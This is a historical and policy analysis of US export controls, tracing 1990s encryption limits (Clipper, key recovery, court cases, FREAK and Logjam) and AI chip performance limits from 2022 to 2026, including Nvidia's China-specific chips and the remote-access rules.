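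In 1994 Matt Blaze, later a co-author of the 1996 report on minimal key lengths, found a way to prevent police access. The receiving chip checked the block meant for the police with a 16-bit checksum, a number calculated from the data. A user could therefore try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would then still be strongly encrypted, but the police couldn't use the block to decrypt it.

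Clipper's commercial problem was worse than its technical one. The administration adopted Clipper for the government's own sensitive but unclassified calls and hoped that industry would follow. But companies strongly objected to government agencies holding the keys, and computer makers doubted that anyone would buy a product whose messages the government could decrypt. The cipher was also secret, so outside experts could not examine it fully and manufacturers could not safely offer it as software. Diffie and Landau write in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that Clipper "never did well in the marketplace".

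In August 1995 the administration offered to ease exports of software with keys of up to 64 bits, if an approved agent held a spare key. It kept the 64-bit limit because foreign users might find a way to disable the spare-key feature. The precaution was sensible, but it meant customers would have to hand over a spare key and still not get the 128-bit encryption available for free in PGP.

### The National Research Council's advice

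The National Research Council committee published its conclusions in May 1996, in a study Congress had asked for. Thirteen of the 16 members had security clearances, and the chairman, Kenneth Dam, was a former under secretary of state. Diffie and Landau recall that many opponents of the administration's policy had expected the committee to support it.

The National Research Council concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It said that no law should restrict encryption within the United States, and that the government should experiment with key recovery before promoting it aggressively. The committee members who had seen classified material thought the public could debate the main questions without it, and rejected the familiar argument that outsiders couldn't judge the policy without seeing the secret evidence.

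The committee wanted to relax the export controls but not abolish them. It recommended that products with 56-bit DES be easy to export and that the government raise the limit periodically as technology improved. Under its proposal, approved companies could buy stronger products if they promised to supply decrypted information in response to a lawful request. Exporters would have to give the government full technical details of their products in confidence, which would help NSA understand the products without revealing any customer's key. Keeping some controls would also "buy time" for the agencies to adapt.

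The committee could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Its own choice of 56 bits, the key length of DES, was also a compromise. It preferred DES because experts had studied the cipher for 20 years, companies could use it without paying a fee, and NSA was already familiar with it. The committee expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only the "most highly motivated and well-funded organizations" would be able to search for its keys. Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation's part-time team did so. The committee's advice to keep raising the limit has held up much better than its choice of 56 bits.

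### A 56-bit key for a promise

On 1 October 1996 Vice President Al Gore announced a new offer, which took effect at the end of December. Companies could export products with keys of any length if the products included key recovery. For two years, they could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they promised to develop it in that time. The government granted these permissions six months at a time so that it could refuse to renew them if a company fell behind.

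Commercial encryption also moved from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Industry had wanted this for years, partly because Commerce normally had to consider whether foreign firms sold comparable products. But President Clinton's order of 15 November 1996 removed that advantage. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* quotes the order as saying that encryption exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. The order added that officials could not discuss foreign availability in public or in court without revealing secrets. The surveys of foreign products could still influence Congress, but an exporter could no longer use them to demand a licence. The Justice Department also gained a say in export decisions.

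The new offer avoided some of Clipper's faults. Companies could choose their own cipher. Private firms could hold the spare keys, and some large users could keep their own. A group of companies formed the Key Recovery Alliance in 1996 to work on marketable products.

But businesses wanted key recovery mainly for stored files. A spare key would be valuable if an employee lost the key to the company's accounts. Hardly anyone needs a spare key for a telephone call or an email in transit, because the people communicating can repeat the message. As the National Research Council had pointed out, users were therefore unlikely to voluntarily adopt key recovery for communications, the part of the scheme eavesdroppers most needed.

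In a report updated in June 1998, a group of cryptographers and computer scientists also warned that key recovery "introduces a new and vulnerable path" to private data. They expected a system large enough to satisfy the police to be expensive and inconvenient.

The scheme also needed other countries to take part, because otherwise customers could buy from foreign firms that kept no spare keys. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, issued guidelines that neither endorsed nor rejected government access to keys. The European Commission expressed strong reservations. Canada, Finland, Germany, France and Taiwan later announced that they would relax or abandon their own requirements.

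Freeh, the FBI's director, told a Senate subcommittee in September 1997 that products made in or imported into the United States should have to include key recovery. Gore said this was the FBI's view and not a change in policy. Still, Freeh's testimony made the voluntary scheme look like a first step towards a compulsory one.

In March 1998 more than 100 companies and organisations formed a coalition to oppose the controls, and some of its members also belonged to the Key Recovery Alliance. The commerce secretary, William Daley, soon conceded that the policy had failed in practice, though he still thought it was right. In September the administration announced that companies could export 56-bit products after a single review, without promising key recovery, to every country except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. This conceded very little, because the foundation's machine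 had found a 56-bit DES key two months earlier. Rules issued in December also allowed exports of stronger encryption to American firms' foreign subsidiaries, insurers, medical users and online merchants, as earlier rules had for banks.

### The 64-bit limit abroad

In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on new key-length limits. They lifted export controls on all products with keys of up to 56 bits and on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. This loosened the rules for the United States but tightened them for some other members, because a previous exemption had let those members export mass-market software with keys of any length. The Bureau of Export Administration described this exemption as a loophole that the agreement had to close.

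American negotiators hoped that countries with loose rules would now restrict strong encryption. But members could still apply the limits as they saw fit, and European governments soon had a reason to want encryption that Americans couldn't break. A report prepared for the European Parliament described Echelon, an electronic eavesdropping network run mainly by the United States and Britain. Many Europeans concluded that it was being used to spy on their companies, and James Woolsey, a former CIA director, acknowledged that this was at least part of its purpose.

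France, once one of the strictest countries, had already relaxed its rules. In January 1999 it stopped requiring users to leave spare keys with an approved third party and allowed them 128-bit encryption, according to *The 1999 Crypto Year-in-Review* (Schneier, 1999). In June 2000 European ministers announced an end to controls on encryption exports within the European Union and to a group of close partners. The new international limit had therefore started to lose its purpose within 18 months.

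### What the courts decided

The rules for source code also raised a free speech question under the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking. If source code is speech, requiring a licence to export it may be a prior restraint.

The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the code of an encryption program he had written. A federal district court in California ruled for him, and in May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains that the judges objected mainly to how the licensing system worked. Officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadlines, and applicants they refused could not appeal to a court. The ruling therefore left open whether a system with better safeguards would be lawful. The dissenting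 judge thought that encryption code was closer to conduct than to speech, because most people used it to protect their messages, not to express ideas.

In September 1999 the appeals court withdrew the three-judge panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel. That rehearing never took place. In January 2000 the court sent the case back to the original three judges because the government had issued new rules. The following month, the Commerce Department reportedly told Bernstein that he could post his code online.

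Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had a similar complaint. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a textbook chapter containing encryption code but needed a licence to put encryption programs on his website. A district court ruled against him in 1998 because it considered code "inherently functional". In April 2000 an appeals court reversed that ruling, holding that the First Amendment protects source code. But it added that judges should consider what code can do, and that national security might sometimes justify regulating code. The appeals court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional.

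Karn, who had wanted to export the diskette, lost his case in 1996. The judge accepted that the government was regulating the code's function rather than its content, and refused to second-guess the president on foreign policy. An appeals court sent the case back to the lower court after the rules changed. The courts had given strong support to the idea that source code can be speech, but the Supreme Court had not ruled on it, and no final judgment had struck down the limits on commercial software.

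### Congress and the rule of January 2000

Members of Congress had been introducing bills to relax the controls since 1996. The most important was the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act. At first it had far too few votes to override the veto Clinton promised. By 1999 it had more than 250 sponsors in the House, a majority of the 435 members.

Five House committees approved versions of the bill that year, but two of them, Armed Services and Intelligence, rewrote it to preserve strict controls. A Senate bill would have allowed 64-bit exports immediately and 128-bit exports by 2002. Neither bill reached a final vote. On 16 September 1999, while the House versions were waiting for the committee that would choose between them, Gore announced that the administration would drop most of the limits itself.

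The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. A company could export encryption with a key of any length to non-government customers after a technical review. "Retail" products, which the public could readily buy and install but not easily modify, could also go to foreign governments. The seven countries remained off limits, and companies had to report many of their sales. After criticism of an earlier draft, the administration also freed published source code that others could use without paying a royalty. In October a further change let companies export to the European Union and eight other countries as soon as they notified the government.

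| Date | What became easier to export | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | An approved cipher |
| December 1996 | 56-bit products | A promise to develop key recovery within two years |
| December 1996 | Products with keys of any length | Built-in key recovery |
| December 1998 | 56-bit products | One review; seven countries excluded |
| January 2000 | Products with keys of any length | One review; most non-retail sales to governments still needed a licence |
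| October 2000 | Most products for 23 countries, including for government buyers | Notice before export |

Key length no longer decided most cases, but the government kept some control over who bought what. Diffie and Landau call the result a "clever compromise" because the retail category left out equipment for large communications networks. Restrictions on that equipment were the most useful to American eavesdroppers, who cared most about foreign national networks.

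The remaining controls seem to have rarely led to a refusal. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration processed 1,094 applications for encryption licences. It approved 842, worth about $1.9 billion, denied nine, and returned the other 243 without a decision. The number of applications was 37 per cent lower than the year before, largely because many exporters no longer needed a licence.

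### Why the government gave way

The growing number of legitimate users who needed encryption explains why the limits fell in 1999 better than technology does. Online shopping had made encryption a concern for almost every business, not only banks and specialists. Technology had made the limits hard to enforce long before then. PGP had been on the internet since 1991, and the government had known for at least as long that people could copy software. The growth of open-source software, which volunteers and companies in many countries develop together, made enforcement harder still. If an American operating system left the country without encryption, foreign programmers could add it themselves, and no single manufacturer was responsible for the result.

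American companies had a commercial reason to fight the controls, though estimates of the damage were uncertain. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a research group, predicted that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002, including indirect effects as well as lost encryption sales. The companies' political importance is clearer. Gore was running for president, and Diffie and Landau say he considered Silicon Valley's support crucial.

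The threat of legislation probably best explains the timing, even though the administration could have vetoed SAFE and the two hostile committee versions made it uncertain that a liberal bill would pass. A new law would have taken control of the rules away from the executive branch. By acting first, the administration could write the exceptions itself and change them later. Because the administration could change the rules, civil liberties groups kept asking Congress to put the new freedoms into law.

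The courts added similar pressure. The Bernstein decision came four months before Gore's announcement, and a final defeat for the government could have ended licensing for source code. Diffie and Landau say the government welcomed the chance to keep the question from the Supreme Court. The January rule's special treatment of published source code fits this account, though it also answered complaints from industry.

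The security agencies had also begun to adapt. NSA accepted the changes, and the administration asked Congress for $80 million over four years for an FBI centre to help police deal with encryption. The armed forces had reason to want stronger encryption in commercial products, because they were buying more ordinary software to save money. If export limits kept that encryption weak, the military would have to pay for special versions.

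The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, later carried the claim that the decision did little damage to intelligence collection because very few people used encryption, which was expensive and awkward and slowed computers down. It added that the growth of the internet gave the agencies far more to read. If this is right, the agencies had overestimated how quickly people would start using encryption once it was available. It also weakens the case for the earlier limits, because inconvenience was already preventing much of the use they were meant to prevent.

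### The rules that remain

The Export Administration Regulations still generally define a controlled encryption product as one that uses a symmetric key of more than 56 bits or an RSA public key of more than 512 bits. Almost every modern product exceeds these limits, but most can be exported without an individual licence. Depending on the product, the exporter may have to classify it, submit it for review or send the government a report. Published source code is mostly free of control.

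Exporters still need licences for embargoed destinations such as Iran and North Korea. They may also need a licence to sell network equipment and other specialised products to governments outside a list of mostly allied countries, or to sell code-breaking tools to government buyers. Encryption designed for military use remains on the munitions list.

### FREAK and Logjam

The old limits also survived in web software. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s designers included "export" methods so that an American server could communicate with a foreign browser limited to weak encryption. Many websites still supported these methods long after January 2000, often because nobody had turned them off.

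In March 2015 a team from the French institute INRIA, Microsoft and other organisations disclosed the FREAK attack, which they described in *A Messy State of the Union* (2015). An attacker who controlled part of the connection could alter the browser's opening message to request export encryption. The website then supplied a 512-bit RSA key. A modern browser should have rejected this key because it had not requested one, but programming errors led several major browsers to accept it.

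The attacker still had to factor the 512-bit number. Schneier had warned in 1999 that such keys were too short, after a team factored one in seven months. By 2015 anyone could factor one in hours with about $100 of rented computing. Some servers used the same export key for many connections, so an attacker could factor it once and reuse the result.

Two months later another group announced Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015). This attack used the export version of Diffie-Hellman, a different method of agreeing on a key, and exploited a flaw in the web security protocol itself rather than a programming error in the browser. The server signed its 512-bit values but not the statement that they belonged to an export method, so the browser could not tell that someone had changed its request.

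Breaking Diffie-Hellman requires a long calculation for the large prime number that a server uses, then a short one for each connection. The researchers spent a week on the first calculation for one common 512-bit prime and could then break individual connections in about a minute. Because 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used that prime, about 7 per cent of the million most popular websites were exposed. Browser makers responded by refusing such short keys, 15 years after American companies gained the right to export longer ones.

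## Performance limits on AI chips since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to limit exports of AI chips based on their speed. The new limits applied to single chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), rather than to whole computers as in the 1990s. GPUs do many simple calculations at once, which suits them to both video games and training, the process in which an AI model learns from data. Nvidia, a Californian company, made most of the GPUs that AI developers used.

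The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), argued that China was using advanced chips to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, plan military operations and watch its own citizens. From 21 October an exporter needed a licence to send China a chip that met both of these conditions:

- Its speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was 4,800 or more.
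- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. This limit, which Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* sets out, counts traffic in both directions but not traffic to memory.

Officials would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning they would refuse unless the applicant gave a strong reason to approve.

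The rule limited the speed of links between chips because no single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time. Developers divide the work among hundreds or thousands of chips, and slow links delay it, just as a slow network delays a cluster. The rule also covered clusters directly by requiring a licence for many items going into a Chinese supercomputer. It defined a supercomputer as a system that could do 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet.

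### The A800 and H800

Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI work, could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 312 by the bit length of 16 gives 4,992, about 4 per cent above the limit. The chip's links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The limits closely matched these figures, whether or not officials based them on the A100.

Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was as fast as the A100 but had links of 400 gigabytes a second. Euronews (2022) reported that Nvidia had told Reuters the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. Nvidia later made the H800 for Chinese customers by slowing the links on the H100, the A100's much faster successor, from 900 gigabytes a second to 400.

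Because a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, slower links were enough to exempt it. Nvidia could export the H800 to China without a licence even though the chip ran at more than three times the speed limit. This complied with the rule as written, and Nvidia had a strong motive to find such a solution because it had estimated that about $400 million in quarterly sales was at risk, according to Fortune (2023).

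### Total processing performance and density

The bureau removed the condition on links in October 2023, so that speed alone could bring a chip under control. This was a direct answer to products designed to the limit. The revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), gave the speed rating a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a formula:

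TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that the chip can do at its theoretical peak. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count this as two operations, so in practice an exporter can multiply the advertised TOPS by the bit length. If a chip handles numbers of several lengths, the exporter uses the length that gives the highest result. Some chips can skip zeros in their data, which lets manufacturers advertise twice the speed, but the formula excludes this gain.

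Many AI chips do twice as many operations a second on numbers half as long. The H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit ones, and both figures give a TPP of about 15,800. A designer therefore can't lower the rating by moving to shorter numbers.

The rule also introduced performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Only silicon made with relatively advanced manufacturing processes counts towards the area. The bureau wanted to prevent manufacturers from avoiding the TPP limit by dividing a design into smaller chips, which nobody had yet done on a large scale. If the H100's design were divided into four chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, well below 4,800, and a buyer could link the four to recover most of the original performance. But each chip would have the same density as the H100, about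 19, so a density limit would still apply.

These were the limits for data-centre chips going to China:

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 25 days' notice, after which the bureau could demand a licence |
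| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | 25 days' notice, after which the bureau could demand a licence |

Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres were unrestricted below a TPP of 4,800, whatever their density. Above that, they qualified for the notice procedure. Data-centre chips with a TPP below 1,600 were also unrestricted at any density, so the rule still allowed clusters of very small chips. It would take ten of these chips to match the rated performance of one H100, and they would need many more connections.

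### Four chips against the limits

The table shows how both rules apply to three data-centre chips and to the GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games. The speeds are Nvidia's figures for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | TOPS | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Links (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
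| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | Free | Free |
| RTX 4090 | 330 | 5,280 | 609 | 8.7 | 64 | Free | Notice |

The A800 and H800 have the same TPP and density as the A100 and H100, so the 2023 rule restricted them too. The RTX 4090 had fallen outside the earlier rule only because gaming cards have slow links. Nvidia replaced it in China with the RTX 4090 D, which had about 11% fewer processing cores and a TPP of roughly 4,700.

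Nvidia also built the H20, which it developed for China after the 2023 rule, to the limits. The chip's TPP is 32 below 2,400, the level at which its density would have made it subject to notice. At its actual TPP, it is exempt only if its density is below 3.2. Its density is 2.9 because it uses a piece of silicon as big as the H100's but has only 15 per cent of the H100's speed. Under the density limit, Nvidia could still sell China a data-centre chip, but it had to use a large, expensive piece of silicon for each one.

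The Bureau of Industry and Security acted faster in 2023 than it could have under the old computer limits, when Congress required a six-month wait before each increase. In the prepublication text of its 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the bureau rejected requests for long delays because Chinese buyers could have used six months to stockpile equipment. Still, they had already been able to buy A800 chips for about a year.

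The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement beyond China to some 40 other countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they took delivery. The bureau recognised that a Chinese company could otherwise order chips through a subsidiary abroad.

### Memory

Like adjusted peak performance, TPP does not measure memory speed. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip must read much of the model from memory. When few users share the chip, it can spend most of its time on this reading. The H20's memory could deliver 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the usual H100, so the H20 was better at running models than its TPP suggests.

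These chips use high-bandwidth memory, a stack of several memory chips placed right beside the processor. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security limited exports of the stacks themselves in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The limit was a memory bandwidth density of 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, and all the high-bandwidth memory then in production was over it. A stack of the kind in the H100, for example, can deliver about 800 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or more than 7 per square millimetre.

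This change targeted a bottleneck, since Chinese firms could design AI processors but depended on foreign suppliers, chiefly in South Korea, for the memory. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs said the December rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry. The rules did not restrict the H20, because the memory limit did not cover memory already packaged with a processor.

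Chinese designers could also have their processors made abroad and misdescribe them to the factory. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security told chip factories to presume that an advanced processor exceeded the limits (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). They could set the presumption aside if, for example, the bureau had approved the designer.

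### The country caps of January 2025

Like the old limits on single computers, the chip limits did not restrict the total that a buyer or a country could accumulate. In its last week in office, the Biden administration published a rule that would have done so. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided the world into three groups:

- The United States and 18 allies faced no cap.
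- China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained subject to a presumption of denial.
- Most other countries could each receive chips with a combined TPP of 790 million from 2025 to 2027.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the cap of 790 million TPP equalled about 50,000 H100s. Companies that met security conditions could get separate, larger allowances, and small orders did not count towards the cap. The rule also restricted exports of the most powerful models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

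The caps responded to concerns about where chips and data centres would be located, rather than to a new chip or bottleneck. Officials feared that smugglers would move chips to China through third countries, and that the largest data centres would end up outside the United States and its closest allies. Nvidia and other companies objected that the rule treated friendly countries as suspects and would push them towards Chinese suppliers.

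The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The reversal was political, since nobody had yet seen how the caps worked in practice. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

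### The H20 decisions of 2025

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. The decision restricted a chip designed to stay just within the published limits, and it covered bandwidth, a bottleneck that TPP doesn't measure. But the government hadn't published a new threshold, so a manufacturer could no longer be sure that it could export a chip without a licence, even if the chip was below all the published thresholds.

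The new requirement lasted about three months in practice. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted, and in August President Trump confirmed that the company would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. The reversal was a political bargain, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had linked it to trade talks with China over rare-earth magnets, and the chip and its possible uses had not changed since April. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, so the licences led to few sales.

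### Case-by-case licences for the H200 class

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, and so the same TPP, but it has more and faster memory. Its TPP is more than six times the H20's.

The Bureau of Industry and Security carried out the decision on 15 January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The revision replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It did not raise the TPP threshold of 4,800, so the H200 still needed a licence.

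The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 is well inside both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X has a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second and, by AMD's published speed, a TPP of about 20,900. The TPP limit is less than 0.5 per cent higher than that, so it seems likely that officials chose the chips before they set the limit. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, exceeds both limits.

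The exporter had to meet several conditions:

- Sales to China would not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that those customers needed.
- Total shipments of the model to China would be no more than half of what the company had shipped for use in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States would test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer would screen its own customers, and the application would list remote users in China and seven other places.

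The volume condition makes it hard to sell another chip designed only for China, as the H20 was. Such a chip has no American sales, so a cap of half its American sales would be zero. The model also had to be on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. Because the chips are made in Taiwan, the testing condition required them to pass through the United States on their way to China. This exposed them to a new 25 per cent import tariff that applied at the same performance thresholds, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains.

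This was another political bargain, though officials also made a commercial argument for it. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau statement (2026) that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for months that keeping American firms out of China would help their Chinese competitors. That may be right, but it doesn't show that the H200 had become less useful to the Chinese armed forces or too common to control.

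### What reached China

By May 2026 the bureau had approved 272,000 chips for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, according to congressional data reported in Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Tencent alone could buy 150,000, although the Pentagon had listed it as a military company in January 2025. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* puts the total for all buyers at nearly 880,000. It adds that Alibaba asked for about 950,000 and was allowed 75,000, so the bureau did turn down a large part of the demand.

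Far fewer chips arrived, and on 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted its technology companies to buy Chinese processors. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent import limited numbers of H200s under Chinese licences. Most of the chips that the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

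Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of the H200 and related products for the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it told investors that it had stopped shipping them, but gave no public reason. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion* (Financial Express, 2026) relays a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, not yet permitted to enter the mainland.

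The last figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the normal price. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those sales or the count is too high. The revenue is much more consistent with deliveries of tens of thousands of chips.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could use advanced chips without importing them by renting time on chips in other countries. The 2023 rule barred exporters from sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether renting time on a chip counted. Data centres in Southeast Asia installed large numbers of GPUs, and Chinese companies became their customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the bureau now says such rentals have been illegal since 2023, which surprised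 many of the companies involved.

The bureau issued an explicit rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. An exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre with advanced chips if it knows that the data centre will make a combined TPP of more than 12 million available to a company from China or another embargoed country. The limit equals about 758 H100s, which have a TPP of 15,824 each. The rule treats data centres that share work as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a cluster between buildings.

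An operator also needs a licence if it starts to serve such customers with chips it already has, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators who were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Systems that only recommend products or posts, such as those used by shops and social networks, are exempt.

The rule also required a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports.

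The gap in the rules was old, and politics better explains why the government closed it in November. US officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, of diverting chips to China. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), scrutiny of Huang's ties to a former Megaspeed executive led him to resign on 12 November, but he returned 11 days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than the bureau itself, with drafting the rule.

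In early December 2026 these were the main limits in force:

| Limit | Applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | Data-centre chips | Licence for about 45 countries, and for companies from China and other embargoed countries anywhere; presumption of denial for China |
| TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Chips sent from the United States to China | Case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions |
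| 2 GB/s per mm² | Separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory | Licence for China and other embargoed countries |
| 12 million combined TPP | Data centres serving companies from China and other embargoed countries | Licence, with case-by-case review |

### Bills before Congress

The November rule controls remote access indirectly, by making a licence for the chips depend on who will use them. A bill from Representative Michael Lawler of New York would extend export law to remote access itself. It has passed the House (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*) but not the Senate.

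Similar language may become law through the annual defence act. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills to it, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would tighten limits on chip-making equipment. Congress had passed a defence act every year for half a century, so the bills had a good chance of becoming law, but none had yet.

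Nvidia and other companies had earlier called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That week, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its software for locating chips.

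## How far the supercomputer record applies to AI chips

Opponents of limits on AI chips often cite the 1990s limits on supercomputers. In *H200*, an essay he republished during the debate over selling that chip to China, James Lewis argues that buyers got around the old MTOPS limits by combining chips too slow to need a licence. He says that officials had to keep changing the thresholds because chips improved so steadily, and that the restrictions encouraged China to build its own chip industry, which he ranks third in the world by output. He expects limits on AI chips to end the same way. He accepts that export controls can make a rival's weapons more expensive and less capable, but thinks this effect is too small to make up for the harm to American companies.

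The supercomputer record supports what Lewis says about combined chips and outdated numbers. It gives less support to his claim that export limits encourage foreign industry, since India's Param computers ran on imported processors and GAO found hardly any foreign company selling fast computers to Tier 3. His examples from other industries are stronger. When the United States blocked exports of satellites and their parts, the European Union subsidised its own component makers. When it refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkey developed its own. But neither the EU nor Turkey faced restrictions on factory equipment comparable to those that now hold back China's chipmakers.

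Drawing on the history of CoCom in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno expect narrow controls to expand, which makes enforcement harder and gives allies more reason to stop cooperating. They also expect the target country to get much of the technology anyway. The US Defense Department calculated that between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, Soviet theft and smuggling cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6. They think the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did, because factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to try anything new. Chinese companies have been much better at adopting foreign technology, and now make 80 per cent of the world's exported solar cells.

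In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the chip controls are working. He compared the plans that Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had published by late 2025. The best American chips were then about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and under those plans they would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. He therefore sees Huawei's progress as a reason to keep the controls rather than loosen them.

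### Who needs the chips, and who can use them

The Stanford study of 1995 asked whether important uses required fast computers, whether countries of concern could pursue those uses, and whether anyone could control the machines. On the second question, China clearly has the engineers, companies and money to use AI chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that experts compared with the best American ones, although the company had used fewer and less advanced chips. Lind and Mastanduno take this ability as a sign that the controls will fail, but it is also the reason to have controls, because denying chips to a country that couldn't use them would achieve nothing.

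Only some of the important uses of AI require restricted chips. *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), which researchers at the Center for a New American Security sent to the Commerce Department, puts the number of chips needed to train a leading general-purpose model at thousands to tens of thousands. The best specialised models, such as those that write code, predict protein sequences or steer robots, need only tens to hundreds, and developers can also train them fairly cheaply on gaming cards. The government wants to keep both kinds of model from the Chinese armed forces, but a chip limit can do little about the specialised ones. The Stanford researchers similarly concluded that a first atomic bomb and most codebreaking needed no more computing power than anyone could buy.

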